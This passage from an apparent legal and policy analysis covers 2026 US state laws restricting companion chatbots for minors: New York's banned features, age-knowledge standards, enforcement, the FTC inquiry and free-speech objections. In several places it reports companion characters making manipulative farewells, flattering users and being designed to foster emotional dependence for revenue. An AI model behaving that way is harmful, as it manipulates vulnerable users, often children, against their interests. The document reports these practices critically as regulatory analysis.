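New York comes close to excluding minors from companion chatbots. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors. The list covers replies suggesting that a character is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions", claims of a personal relationship, emotional appeals, and "flattery or sycophancy". Taken literally, it would prohibit almost everything a dragon character does. The law has no exemption for video games, so it may apply to characters in Fortnite and Roblox that the other states' laws don't cover.

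One item on New York's list bars a chatbot from using personal matters that a minor mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Better memory is one of the benefits of Character.AI's subscription, and this rule would make that benefit of almost no use to a minor. Compliance is easy to test, because an inspector can mention a chemistry exam, come back the next day and see whether the chatbot mentions it.

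DLA Piper (2026) argues that Connecticut's law may also go further than the state intended and in effect ban chatbots for under-18s, because its definition seems to include every general assistant and developers can't reliably prevent particular outputs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill over a similar concern. But Connecticut requires measures that meet industry standards, not ones that always work, so DLA Piper's reading is probably too pessimistic. If those standards are low, the law may be weak.

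All these protections depend on what a company knows about its users' ages. California's duties apply when a company "knows" that a user is a minor. Washington's law has the same standard but also covers chatbots directed at minors. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it doesn't define knowledge or require companies to check ages, so a company can reduce its duties by not finding out how old its users are. Oregon and Connecticut also cover users whom the company has reason to believe are minors. This makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance when a child has written about homework and bedtime. However, Connecticut also protects a company that had reason to believe the user was an adult, and a false birthdate might be enough.

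New York's bill would let a company offer the forbidden features only to users it has confirmed are adults by an approved method, which can't be the user's own word. Everyone else gets the restricted version, so companies have a reason to check ages. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects that restricting unchecked users contradicts the bill's own definition of a minor, which requires actual knowledge. The objection has some merit as a point about drafting, but companies are likely to worry more about losing adults who don't want to prove their age.

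### Who can sue

The states also differ in who enforces the rules and what a breach could cost.

| State | Who can sue | Money and other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| California | People injured by a breach | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon | People injured by a breach | The same amounts |
| Washington | The attorney general and injured people, under consumer law | Remedies under that law |
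| Connecticut | The attorney general only | Remedies under consumer law |
| New York | The attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, damages, and destruction of data and algorithms |

Liability raises the cost of harm under every revenue model. Even a $1,000 award is large compared with the revenue from a character's pleas to stay. In the earlier calculation, the most effective farewell brought in about 2 cents a month from a free user who said goodbye every day, so one award would cancel a month's gain from 50,000 such users. But the user has to notice the breach and prove an injury. A child who lost sleep may find the injury difficult to prove, particularly in Washington, where private claims under the consumer protection act require an injury to business or property. Someone who paid for a subscription has a clearer claim than a free user, but most minors probably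 don't pay.

In New York, a court can take the profits from a violation and order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm" trained on it. That could include the reward model, so the company couldn't just pay a fine and keep the chatbot's behaviour. Penalties may still fail to deter a company that is running out of money. Character.AI was losing at least $8 million a month before its bankruptcy, so a fine due in two years would have been a minor concern.

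States can also use their general consumer laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### What the Federal Trade Commission is asking

In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry by ordering Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they "monetize user engagement" and "develop and approve characters". This inquiry comes closest to examining whether revenue shapes characters.

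The FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 for the study, using a power to conduct research that has no specific law enforcement purpose, so the study can gather evidence but cannot itself impose a penalty. The FTC appears to have published no findings, and in June 2026 its chairman still described the report as forthcoming. A comparable FTC study of social media companies took almost four years.

The FTC's study is limited because it includes the largest firms but only one company that specializes in companions. It leaves out Replika and Chai. It also leaves out PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates of manipulative farewells in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. If companies that earn their revenue from companionship tune their characters differently from those that earn it from search or social media, the FTC will have little basis for comparison.

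In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a separate complaint with the FTC about Replika. The 67-page complaint (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*) accused the app's maker, Luka, of deceptive marketing and of designing the app to encourage emotional dependence. Such a complaint asks the agency to investigate but does not prove the accusations, and the FTC appears not to have announced any action on this one.

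The two accusations against Luka would need different evidence. The FTC could check Luka's marketing claims against the research behind them. To show that Luka made users dependent in order to sell to them, it would need internal records, such as tests of whether attached users were more likely to subscribe. The audit by Rauh and colleagues provides some evidence for the second accusation, since it found that Replika's subscription screens showed the user's companion in the background.

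### Free speech and vagueness

The main constitutional objection to these laws is that they restrict what a chatbot may write because of its content. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors on that ground, and characters in chatbot stories resemble characters in games. New York's law is the most vulnerable of the five to this objection because it forbids a chatbot to give a minor a "personal opinion", which would include telling a teenager that one novel is better than another.

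Supporters can cite Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case, which declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech, though it was an early decision by a single trial judge. Courts also give less protection to commercial speech, which makes Washington's and Connecticut's rules on soliciting purchases easier to defend. In September 2025, the federal appeals court that covers California refused to block most of an earlier state law on addictive social media feeds for minors. That case concerned how a platform arranges other people's posts, so it supports rules on rewards and notifications better than rules on what a character may write. No court appears to have ruled on any of the five chatbot laws.

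Some critics object that the law is too vague for a company to tell in advance what it forbids. JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* criticises Oregon's "ambiguous and undefined terms", a more serious problem because each violation can cost $1,000. Nobody can say exactly when praise becomes "excessive", and Ambrose makes the same point about sycophancy. A cautious company might respond by making its characters cold or refusing to serve minors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar concern about California's separate law on social media. According to Lecher, it argued that a broad definition of "addictive features" would in effect ban under-16s from the platforms.

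Rules on goodbyes are less vulnerable to this criticism. They apply at a moment that anyone can identify, and the goodbye audit showed that people can agree on which replies are manipulative. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 tests, which suggests that companies can comply. But that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 1.5%, so a law that punished every failure would still be unfair. New York's attorney general, who can issue regulations, could publish a standard test and a maximum rate of manipulative replies.

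Narrower wording is also risky, because companies help write it. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have sought language that would exempt some of their main products. Precise rules on how chatbots handle goodbyes and purchases would be easier to defend in court than New York's list, but they would need to cover any chatbot that acts as a companion to a child, including general assistants and characters in games.
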